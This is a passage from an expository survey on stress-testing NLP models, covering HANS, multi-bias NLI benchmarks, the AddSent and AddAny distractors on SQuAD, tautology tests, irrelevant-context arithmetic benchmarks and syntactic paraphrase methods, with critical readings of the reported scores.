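The averages don't show how widely accuracy varied between templates. On the non-entailed overlap cases, BERT scored 39% on conjunctions ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" → "The actor saw the doctor") and 0% on subject-object swaps ("The judge called the lawyer" → "The lawyer called the judge"). For conditionals, it correctly rejected 49% of the hypotheses taken from inside the "if" clause ("If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" → "The doctor resigned") but none of those taken from outside it ("The lawyer danced"), although the premise doesn't establish those either.

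These percentages are easier to interpret alongside BERT's results on similar sentences with the opposite label. The table gives the share of pairs for which BERT answered "non-entailment", calculated from the accuracies McCoy and colleagues report.

| Sentence type | Wrongly, on entailed pairs | Rightly, on non-entailed pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passives | 0% | 0% |
| Conjunctions (overlap set) | 23% | 39% |
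| Clause after "because" / after "if" or "unless" | 0% | 49% |
| Main clause beside "although" / beside "if" or "unless" | 0% | 0% |
| Clause after "remembered that" / after "said that" | 1% | 22% |
| Sentence opening with "certainly" / with "probably" | 0% | 8% |

The 39% on conjunctions now looks less impressive, because BERT also rejected 23% of the conjunction pairs it should have accepted. Part of its success there may come from a general tendency to reject such pairs. The 49% is better evidence of skill than its closeness to chance suggests. BERT never rejected a clause after "because", so it must have been responding to the difference between "because" and "if". On passives it made no distinction, and accepted "The actor paid the judge" whether the actor had paid or been paid.

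### What a low score on HANS establishes

A model could fail the non-entailed half of HANS without following any of the shortcuts, for example by answering "entailment" whenever a sentence is unlike its training data. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the models' behaviour is consistent with the shortcuts, and these scores don't support a stronger claim.

A low score also doesn't prove that a network lacks the relevant information. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned three networks on MNLI and scored them on each HANS label separately. All three got at least 97% of the entailed pairs right. On the non-entailed pairs, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) scored 9.6%, BERT 32.4% and RoBERTa 50.1%. Delbari and Pilehvar then replaced BERT's output layer with a new linear classifier, fitted to BERT's internal representations of the HANS pairs. The new classifier separated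 the two labels with 95.6% accuracy, compared with about 56% when they shuffled the labels. They conclude that BERT had captured the distinction but its output layer drew the boundary in the wrong place.

Their conclusion may credit BERT with too much. Every HANS template has a single label, so a classifier fitted to HANS could do well by learning to recognise the templates. Shuffling the labels of individual examples does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between template and label. A stricter test would fit the classifier on some templates and score it on others. The result does show that BERT's representations differ between the two kinds of sentence, so BERT retains some information beyond the words themselves.

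BERT's scores also vary between studies. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that a normally trained BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS, with only 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap cases. Delbari and Pilehvar's BERT, trained for five passes, scored 65.0% on HANS. Some of this variation is chance, since *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found large differences between models with similar ordinary test scores. Length of training also matters. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) got 52% after three passes through MNLI, but they note that training for more than ten improves the HANS score significantly.

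### HANS scores of prompted language models

Size alone did not make language models good at HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 51.6% accuracy for a model with 530 billion parameters when the prompt contained no examples. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 60.0% and then 73.2%, while the much smaller GPT-2 stayed near 50%.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, split the scores by label for ten models. Each prompt contained eight solved examples from MNLI, followed by a pair from HANS. In a second version, the solved examples included reasoning written out in words, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. These are six of the ten:

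| Model | Entailed | Not entailed | Entailed, with reasoning | Not entailed, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% | 82% | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 91% | 97% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 64% | 97% | 58% |
| PaLM | 98% | 60% | 99% | 55% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 100% | 46% |
| CodeLlama | 89% | 69% | 68% | 79% |

Most of the models did much better than the networks of 2019 on non-entailed pairs, but most still leaned towards "entailment". Without written-out reasoning, GPT-4 and text-davinci-002 had almost the same overall accuracy, 80.5% and 81.5%, which did not show the difference in their errors. GPT-4 mostly erred in the direction the shortcuts predict, while text-davinci-002 mostly erred in the opposite direction.

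Written-out reasoning lowered accuracy on non-entailed pairs for eight of the ten models. Mueller and colleagues conclude that it can make a model more prone to the shortcuts. GPT-3's drop from 82% to 2% is hard to explain in any other way, but the smaller changes are less certain. Each figure is based on 300 examples, so the standard error is nearly three points, and GPT-4's drop from 64% to 58% could be noise. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the four models left out of the table, scored 8% and 9% on the two kinds of pair with reasoning. A model that favoured one label would do well on the pairs with that label, so these scores more likely mean that it often failed to give a usable answer.

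That finding dates from 2023, before developers trained models specifically to reason before answering. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models on questions about sentences of rising complexity. Like HANS, it aims to separate the use of structure from shortcuts. On the hardest questions at its sixth level, turning on Claude's reasoning mode raised accuracy from 18.0 to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6 to 60.8% for implausible ones. About two in five answers were still wrong.

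Later studies report higher HANS scores than those of 2019, but the scores are still far from perfect. *Lost in Inference* tested Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models, and found that HANS still separated better models from worse ones. Min and colleagues got 82% from GPT-4o, both with no examples in the prompt and with five. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.2% for Qwen3-235B, 73.7% for Gemma3-27B and 65.5% for Llama3.1-8B without examples, and between 3 and 5 points more with three examples from MNLI. Neither of the last two studies splits these scores by label, so it is unclear how many of the errors follow the shortcuts. There appear to be no published HANS scores for GPT-5 or later OpenAI models, or for recent Claude and Gemini models.

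Min and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning, which sets out who did what to whom. Its HANS accuracy rose five points to 87%, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 91 to 75%. They attribute the gain on HANS to the graphs exaggerating small differences between the sentences, which makes the model answer "no" more often. It gave 1,759 more "no" answers on HANS. If it answered all 30,000 questions, the gain amounts to about 1,500 more correct answers, so most of the extra "no" answers must have been right. The graphs therefore helped the model reject pairs it had wrongly accepted, but answering "no" more often hurt its accuracy on MNLI, where sentences with different graphs often mean the same thing.

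### Several cues at once

HANS tests one kind of clue, the match between hypothesis and premise. Sun and colleagues asked what happens when several clues point to the same wrong answer. They built a benchmark called MB-Ben from templates, using five cues that each make "entailment" more likely as an answer:

- The hypothesis is much shorter than the premise.
- One of the sentences contains a speculative word such as "might" or "probably".
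- The two sentences share most of their words.
- An automatic measure rates their meanings as very similar.
- The premise gives someone a job held mostly by men, and the hypothesis calls that person "he".

One version contains all five cues in every example, and another contains a random three of them. Each version has 6,000 examples, divided equally among entailment, neutral and contradiction.

| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
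| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Every model scores much lower with five cues than with three, and reasoning hardly helps with five. Sun and colleagues conclude that language models have become more robust to individual simple biases but are still misled by a combination. They support this partly by comparing MB-Ben with HANS, which they treat as a test with a single bias. But guessing gives 33% on MB-Ben, which has three labels, and 50% on HANS. Gemma3-27B scored 73.7% on HANS and 71.8% on MB-Ben with three cues. As a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, these results are 47% and 58%, so by this measure Gemma did better with more cues. With five cues it scored 46.7%, or 20% of that distance, so the drop from three cues to five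 appears in both measures.

It is less clear that the number of cues caused the drop. MB-Ben's "neutral" examples depend on the last cue in the list. In one, the premise is that Alex, a constable, patrols the city to document its architecture, and the hypothesis is that "he" probably does so. The official answer is "neutral", because Alex might be a woman. Many sensible readers would assume that "he" refers to Alex and answer "entailment". A model that read every such example this way, and made no other mistakes, would score 66.7%. The three models in the table scored between 55 and 63% with five cues, so the disputed label could account for most of their errors. However, Sun and colleagues report that models also made more errors on contradictions than on entailments, which the disputed label can't explain.

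The occupation cue also stands out when Sun and colleagues test the cues individually. They gave GPT-5.1 sets of examples split equally among the three labels. With any one of the other four cues present, it answered "entailment" for 39 to 43% of the examples, a fairly mild bias. With the occupation cue, it answered "entailment" for 59% and "neutral" for only 6%, so this cue biased its answers substantially even on its own. The three-cue version uses a random selection of cues, so some of its examples lack the occupation cue, while every five-cue example has it. A better test of whether biases add up would leave this cue out and vary the number of the others.

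### What templates gain and what they cost

The main advantage of templates is that the writer knows which words the two sentences share, which label is correct and which shortcut would give the wrong label, and can change one of these without changing the others. Examples written by crowdworkers or made by editing existing text rarely allow this. Templates also make it easy to generate many examples. With a thousand examples from one template, the standard error of a model's accuracy on that template is below 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to show that BERT treats "if" and "unless" clauses differently from passives.

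But this precision applies only to the template. We would learn very little about other sentence structures from another thousand fillings of "The N1 V the N2", and HANS has just fifteen templates on which the shortcuts fail. The choice of templates can greatly affect the averages. BERT's 16% on non-entailed constituent cases is an average over five templates, and it would fall to about 8% without the one for clauses after "if" and "unless". McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT may have done worse on subsequences than on constituents because of the cases they chose.

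The sentences are also unlike most English. They are short and use a small vocabulary of people and simple actions, and some would be hard to read in any context. "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager" lacks the usual comma after "presented", so readers are likely to think the actors presented the professors. An error on such a sentence may reflect its difficulty rather than a shortcut. Strangeness alone is unlikely to explain the 2019 results, because scores were near-perfect on entailed pairs, which use similar words, and especially because people were about equally accurate on both labels. It may still explain the results for individual subcases.

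A model can also learn the templates. Because every template has a fixed label, a network trained on examples from the same thirty templates can get nearly all of HANS right without learning anything that would help it elsewhere. HANS may also be in the training text of language models. *Lost in Inference* found almost no effect of such contamination on the benchmarks it studied, but this result covers only Llama and Mistral models from 2024 or earlier. To test a newer model for these shortcuts, it is better to write new templates, and to add more sentence structures rather than more examples of each.

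## Adding text that should not change the answer

To avoid the unnatural sentences that templates produce, a researcher can start from an ordinary test example and add text that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Jia and Liang did this with SQuAD. They added a sentence to the passage instead of rewording it, because reliable paraphrases are hard to generate, whereas an added sentence only has to avoid contradicting the correct answer.

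Their adversaries turn an example $(p, q, a)$ into $(p+s, q, a)$, where $s$ is the added text. They always put $s$ at the end of the passage, because at the beginning it would take the place of the topic sentence, and in the middle it could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

### How AddSent builds a distracting sentence

The main adversary, AddSent, produces a sentence that resembles an answer to the question. Here are its four steps for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

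1. **Alter the question.** AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It replaces names and numbers with a nearby word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If this step changes nothing, AddSent returns the original example.
2. **Choose a fake answer.** Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and gave each type one fixed fake answer. The real answer here is a proper noun that their software did not recognise as a named entity, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
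3. **Make a statement.** About 50 handwritten rules over constituency parses combine the altered question with the fake answer. One rule turns "What NP VP?" into "The NP of [answer] VP", which gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Correct and filter.** Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence to fix its grammar, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible. AddSent tries the surviving versions on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer.

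The finished sentence is odd, but it's about NBC and foreign distribution, so it doesn't answer a question about ABC and domestic distribution. If no version passes the filter, the average includes the original example unchanged, so the published scores, if anything, understate the effect of the added sentences.

### The three variants

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, distinguish white-box from black-box access to a model. A white-box adversary knows everything about the network, including its parameters and gradients, so it can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. A black-box adversary can only submit inputs and observe outputs. None of Jia and Liang's adversaries needs white-box access, but some need far more black-box access than others.

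AddOneSent needs no access. It adds a randomly chosen sentence from those that the crowdworkers approved, so every model gets the same altered examples.

AddAny ignores grammar and searches for a sequence of ten words that misleads one particular model:

1. Start with ten random words from a list of 1,000 common English words.
2. Go through the ten positions in random order. At each one, the candidates are 20 random common words and every word of the question.
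3. Query the model with each candidate in place, and keep the one that gives the lowest expected F1.
4. Stop as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 of zero. Otherwise, make up to six passes through the positions, with four more random starting sequences after the third pass.

The expected F1 averages over all the answers $\hat a$ to which the model assigns some probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid p+s,\, q)\; F_1(\hat a, a)$$

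Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the rest to answers that share no words with it. A new word that lowers this to 0.7 doesn't change the model's top answer, but it lowers the expected F1 from 0.9 to 0.7, so the search keeps it. If the adversary could observe only the top answer, most candidate words would appear to have no effect. AddAny therefore needs the model's probabilities, and for a ten-word question, one pass with one sequence takes about 300 queries.

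AddCommon runs the same search but excludes the question's words from the candidates. Jia and Liang included it to test whether text could distract a model without repeating words from the question.

### Results on SQuAD

Jia and Liang measured F1 on 1,000 random examples from SQuAD's development set, because the test set is not public. They developed the adversaries on two networks, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines several models. The table gives the average F1 over these four.

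| Adversary | Added text | Access needed | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | None | 75.6 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, chosen at random | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most damaging of up to five approved sentences | The model's answer to each version | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Probabilities, over up to thousands of queries | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten words, either common or from the question | Probabilities, over up to thousands of queries | 6.7 |

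They then ran AddSent on twelve more published models that they had not used during development. The average score across all sixteen fell from 75.4 to 36.4, while people were much less affected. The two versions of a network called Mnemonic Reader did best, about six points ahead of the others. Jia and Liang suggest it did better because it has a layer that relates distant parts of the passage, which may help it gather the evidence for the real answer.

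The sixteen models still averaged 46.6 with AddOneSent, so about three quarters of the drop came from adding any approved sentence, and only the rest from choosing the most damaging one for each model.

AddAny's word sequences are gibberish, yet they lowered scores far more than AddSent's grammatical sentences did. The four models evidently could select an answer from text that was not a well-formed sentence. AddCommon's result is stranger, since adding common words with no particular connection to the question lowered the models' scores by nearly 30 points.

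### Which examples misled the models

Jia and Liang examined how AddSent caused errors on questions that the four models had originally answered exactly right. When a model got one of these questions wrong after the change, its new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The models were therefore treating the distracting sentence as the relevant one, not just getting worse at finding answers in a longer passage.

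The models were more likely to still answer correctly when the question repeated a sequence of words from the original passage. For the BiDAF ensemble, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared a four-word sequence with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The ensemble also did better on short questions, and those of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which may remove most of the resemblance when the question is short but not when it is long.

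Both patterns suggest that the models chose the sentence that shared the most words with the question. If the original passage already contained a close match, the models were less likely to choose the distracting sentence.

This is good evidence of word matching but only indirect evidence about syntax. In 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble, 75 of the added sentences had a different name from the question, 33 had an antonym and 17 had a different number or date (some had more than one change). A model could have rejected nearly all of them by noticing that a key word was wrong, without working out who did what to whom. HANS is a stricter test of structure because its misleading hypotheses use only words from the premise.

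### Whether examples made for one model mislead another

AddSent and AddAny both tailor the added text to a target model, so Jia and Liang also tested each model on the examples altered for the other three. The averages here come from their individual results.

| Examples chosen against | AddSent | AddAny |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model being scored | 31.3 | 6.7 |
| One of the other three models | 36.1 | 51.0 |

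AddSent's examples transferred well between models. When a sentence was chosen to mislead one model, the other models scored an F1 of 36.1, compared with 43.4 when the sentence was chosen at random. The same sentences therefore tended to mislead different models, as one would expect if the models all relied on similar word matching.

Most of AddAny's extra effect did not transfer to other models. The exception was between closely related models, where sequences found for the BiDAF ensemble reduced the single BiDAF model to 25.0. AddAny's 6.7 therefore mainly measures how far a search aimed at one network can lower that network's score. The 51.0 better reflects the weakness the networks share, and it is still about 25 points below their ordinary score.

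### Tautologies in natural language inference

Adding a sentence is riskier in NLI, where the label depends on everything in the premise and hypothesis. If the hypothesis gains a new claim, the premise may no longer entail it. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, solved this by adding only tautologies, statements that are true whatever else is the case. Joining a true statement to a sentence with "and" doesn't change when the sentence is true:

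$$p \land \text{True} = p$$

The label must therefore stay the same. Naik and colleagues made three altered versions of MNLI's development set:

- The "word overlap" test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
- The "negation" test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- The "length mismatch" test adds "and true is true" to the premise five times.

They had chosen these after reading a strong model's mistakes on MNLI, many of which seemed to involve word overlap or negation. They tested six models, which scored 63.5–74.2% on the ordinary matched examples. Accuracy fell to 47–58% on the word overlap test, 40–52% on negation, and 48–64% on length mismatch.

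The name "word overlap" is slightly misleading, since the added words make the two sentences less alike. The test complements HANS because a model that relies on overlap could reject an entailed hypothesis just because some of its words don't appear in the premise. This error would be oversensitivity, whereas HANS and AddSent reveal overstability.

Naik and colleagues' explanation is that the models answered "neutral" when the sentences had too little in common. This fits some models better than others. On the word overlap test, the model with the highest ordinary score lost 27 points. Based on the published error rates, its wrong "neutral" answers rose from about 9% of all examples to 23%, which accounts for only about half of the loss. The runner-up's wrong "neutral" answers rose from about 9% to 35%. That increase was larger than its 15-point loss because its other errors became rarer.

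The negation result also differs from what annotation artifacts would predict. Words like "not" are a clue to contradiction in MNLI, so adding one should produce more wrong "contradiction" answers, but it didn't. The extra errors were again mostly "neutral". Yet every model did worse with "false is not true" than with "true is true", by 3 to 10 points on matched examples, and the small drop in overlap from one additional word seems a weak explanation for that.

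### Irrelevant statements in arithmetic problems

Researchers have since applied the same idea to large language models, mostly using GSM8K, a set of over 8,000 grade-school word problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 of these problems and made many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. One problem is about how many tickets Jeanne needs for fairground rides. The added sentence might be about how far her neighbour travels to the bus station or someone's shoe size.

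They built the sentences from templates and varied three things: whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and didn't affect the answers. The set, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems, and they used 4,000 of them in their experiments.

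Shi and colleagues report two kinds of accuracy. Micro accuracy is the ordinary share of altered problems that the model solves. Macro accuracy is stricter, because it counts an original problem as solved only if the model solves every altered version of it. With $\mathcal{B}$ for the set of original problems, $\mathcal{P}(b)$ for the altered versions of problem $b$, and $\mathbb{1}$ for a function that is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise,

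$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{every problem in } \mathcal{P}(b) \text{ is solved}\big]$$

Micro accuracy is comparable to AddOneSent, and macro accuracy is comparable to a version of AddSent that can choose from about 40 sentences instead of five. OpenAI's Codex, using chain-of-thought prompting, solved 95% of the original problems. With the added text, its micro accuracy was 72.4% and its macro accuracy was 6%.

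Macro accuracy falls quickly even when errors are rare, so the 6% is less alarming than it looks. A model that solved each altered problem with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, would solve all 40 versions of a problem only about 45% of the time. The 95% is also somewhat inflated. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and some of those solutions may have been lucky, in which case almost any change to the wording would have lowered accuracy by a few points. This selection is unlikely to explain a loss of more than 20 points, or the differences between kinds of sentence. Codex solved 80.7% of the problems with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% of those with an on-topic one.

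In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variable names and numbers. They then created GSM-NoOp by adding statements that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

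| Model | Without the added statement | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models match patterns from their training data rather than reason. They note that models tend to turn any statement into an operation, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. This describes many of the errors well, but a model that always did this would fail nearly every problem in GSM-NoOp, and o1-preview solved more than three quarters of them. The results are better evidence that models ignore irrelevant statements unreliably than that they cannot ignore them at all.

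### Reasoning models

The models in those two studies are now old. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that newer models trained to reason before answering keep a high accuracy on GSM-IC even when they reason for longer. The team therefore wrote new problems with very easy questions and more elaborate distractions. A typical prompt begins with "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have, and the answer is always two. One to five irrelevant statements come in between, either about mathematics, such as probabilities, or in the form of Python code.

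With mathematical distractions and little or no reasoning, the models were almost perfect. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90%, while OpenAI's o3 was steadier. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70 to 30% with five distractions when Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The longer answers may have been worse because the model was already confused, not because it reasoned for longer. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's steep decline did not appear. Claude Opus 4's decline did, so longer reasoning probably caused some of its errors.

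In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on eleven existing benchmarks with three kinds of added text: a random document, a random chat history, and text that a language model had written to resemble the question. The table covers three of the benchmarks: AIME25 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MultihopRAG (questions that require several documents).

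| Model and benchmark | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Text resembling the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME25 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, AIME25 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, GPQA | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
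| DeepSeek-R1-0528, MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME25 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 |

Every score fell, but how far depended heavily on the combination of model, benchmark and added text. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so its smaller differences could be noise, but Gemini's drop on MultihopRAG is much too large to be noise. The correct answers to the MultihopRAG questions must usually have been recoverable, since gpt-oss-120b lost less than five points on them. This suggests that the added text did not make the test unfair by contradicting those answers.

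Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, gives an exaggerated impression. The drop was for a small model with 8 billion parameters, and it was calculated from the harmonic mean of the eleven scores, which depends mostly on the lowest ones. The model scored only 0.8 on one benchmark. With an ordinary average, its drop would be about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest drop would be 29% rather than 38%.

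Two studies of school mathematics in Bangla also found losses in accuracy. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20% when each problem included two irrelevant details. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 points. Some ordinary models lost up to 41 points, but the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. The most damaging additions were quantities belonging to someone or something related to the subject of the problem. Similarly, Shi and colleagues' on-topic sentences did more damage than their off-topic ones. Part of these losses may be due to the language, since models are generally trained on less text in Bangla than in English.

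All of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and the sizes of the losses may not apply to later ones.

### Could the added statement be relevant after all?

People normally assume that a writer mentions something for a reason, especially in an exam question. A model that uses an "irrelevant" statement may therefore be making a sensible guess about what the question means. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that it may be desirable for a model to try to use all the information in a prompt.

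The objection is convincing for some problems in GSM-NoOp. One gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer is $60, because donating food doesn't change what it cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. But the donation is in the question's "if" clause, so a careful student might well think it was meant to count. The mistake is clearer in another problem, which gives current prices and includes the fact that they were 10% lower last year. The question is what Liam should pay now. The total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

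Tautologies are a different case because people don't normally end sentences with "and true is true", so a reader might look for a hidden purpose in the phrase. Naik and colleagues checked this by having people label the altered pairs. The participants' labels agreed with the official ones for 91% of the word overlap examples and 85% of the length mismatch examples. This is similar to the agreement on ordinary MNLI pairs, so the odd phrasing evidently didn't affect people's judgments much.

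For arithmetic, Shi and colleagues' off-topic sentences test the objection better than GSM-NoOp does. Readers would not expect a shoe size to affect the number of fairground tickets, yet these sentences lowered Codex's score by about 14 points. Lee and colleagues added random documents and chats that were also unrelated to the questions, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on GPQA by 12 points.

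Another approach is to tell the model that some of the information may be irrelevant. If the errors came only from the reasonable assumption that exam questions contain only relevant information, this should remove most of them. Shi and colleagues added the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions", and Codex's accuracy rose from 72.4 to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. A solved example containing an irrelevant sentence helped about as much. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, each containing an irrelevant statement that the solution ignored. Llama3-8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

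So the objection explains some of the errors but not most, and it doesn't rule out a shortcut. Nearly every number in a school problem is there to be used, so the rule "use every number" gives the right answer on most training examples. A model could have learned this rule without any idea of what an examiner would want, and it would then make the same mistake with the kiwis.

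## Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning

Syntactic paraphrases test for oversensitivity. They change a sentence's structure but keep its meaning and, ideally, nearly all of its words, so a model's answer should stay the same. Researchers first produced these paraphrases with handwritten rules. They now mostly ask language models to write them, which is easier but makes it harder to know exactly what changed.

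### Passives, fronted phrases and clefts

The simplest rules rearrange a sentence in one fixed way.

| Change | Original | Reworded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active to passive | "A woman is using a large umbrella." | "A large umbrella is being used by a woman." |
| Fronting a phrase | "The doctor slept after the meeting." | "After the meeting, the doctor slept." |
| It-cleft | "Alice is driving a car." | "It is Alice who is driving a car." |

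None of these changes who did what, but each shifts the emphasis. They can also affect scope, meaning which part of the sentence a word like "not" or "every" applies to, and then the correct label may change too:

- "Every student read a book" allows each student to have read a different one. "A book was read by every student" suggests that they all read the same one.
- "The doctor didn't leave because of the noise" may mean that she left for some other reason. "Because of the noise, the doctor didn't leave" can only mean that she stayed.
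- "The man isn't wearing a hat" leaves open whether anyone is. "It is not the man who is wearing a hat" suggests that someone else is, so it conflicts with the hypothesis "Nobody is wearing a hat".

Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, wrote a program that turns SNLI hypotheses, including the umbrella example, into the passive. The program finds the main verb and the phrases for who acted and what they acted on, swaps the two phrases, adds "by" and adjusts the verb. It could convert about a quarter of the test hypotheses.

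All three of the models they trained on ordinary SNLI scored lower on the passives than on the full test set. ESIM went from 87.9 to 80.8%, and a fine-tuned transformer (the same family of network as BERT) went from 89.8 to 84.3%. Some of this difference may come from which hypotheses the program could convert. Decomposable Attention lost the least, going from 84.6 to 83.0%, but it ignores word order, so a passive sentence gives it almost the same input as the active one. Its small drop is therefore not evidence of grammatical skill. A model can do well on a paraphrase test by ignoring syntax, and only a test that changes the meaning would reveal this.

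*Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Shengshuo et al., 2020) used a much larger set of rules, the English Resource Grammar, which took linguists more than twenty years to write. The grammar can convert a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning and generate sentences from such a representation. To make a cleft, the program adds a cleft element to the representation, generates the sentences the grammar allows for the result, and keeps the one GPT-2 rates most probable. The program succeeded on about a fifth of the pairs in SNLI and MNLI.

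Li and colleagues made the same change to the premise and the hypothesis and kept the original label. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI pairs fell from 91.9% to 85.2% with clefts and from 95.3% to 91.0% with passives. This comparison is fairer than the one for SNLI because the scores before and after each change come from the same pairs. Labels that the rewording made wrong may also explain part of the drop, since experts agreed with only 92% of the labels in a sample of these pairs. For example, the program turned "The man isn't wearing a hat" into "It is not the man that a hat is being worn by", which has the problem described above.

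### A network that rewrites sentences to order

Each rule handles only the construction it was written for. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, instead trained a network to rewrite any sentence in a requested structure. The method has six steps:

1. **Collect paraphrases.** They took a corpus of over 50 million English sentence pairs that other researchers had made by back-translation. Those researchers started with English sentences and their Czech counterparts, then had a machine translate the Czech into English. This gave a second English version of each sentence.
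2. **Parse both versions.** For a pair $(s_1, s_2)$, an automatic parser produces the constituency parses $p_1$ and $p_2$. The parse $p_2$ then serves as a label for the syntactic change, so nobody has to annotate the pairs by hand.
3. **Train the paraphraser.** The network receives the sentence $s_1$ and the parse $p_2$, and learns to produce $s_2$. It also trains on the pairs in reverse.
4. **Expand a parse template.** Few users would want to write out a full parse, so they supply only its top two levels. For "She drove home." the full parse is `(S (NP (PRP)) (VP (VBD) (NP (NN))) (.))` and the template is `(S (NP) (VP) (.))`. A second network turns the template and the parse of the input sentence into a full parse.
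5. **Write the paraphrase.** The paraphraser produces one word at a time, drawing on both the input sentence and the full parse.
6. **Filter.** The program discards a paraphrase if its overlap with the original in short word sequences is below 0.5, or if an automatic measure of similarity in meaning is below 0.7.

The fourth step is necessary because the paraphraser relies heavily on the full parse to determine sentence length and clause order. When Iyyer and colleagues gave it only a template, it often produced short, formulaic sentences that lost the original meaning.

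In the fifth step, the part of the network that writes the output, the decoder, updates its internal state $h_t$ before each word:

$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}([w_{t-1};\, a_t;\, z_t])$$

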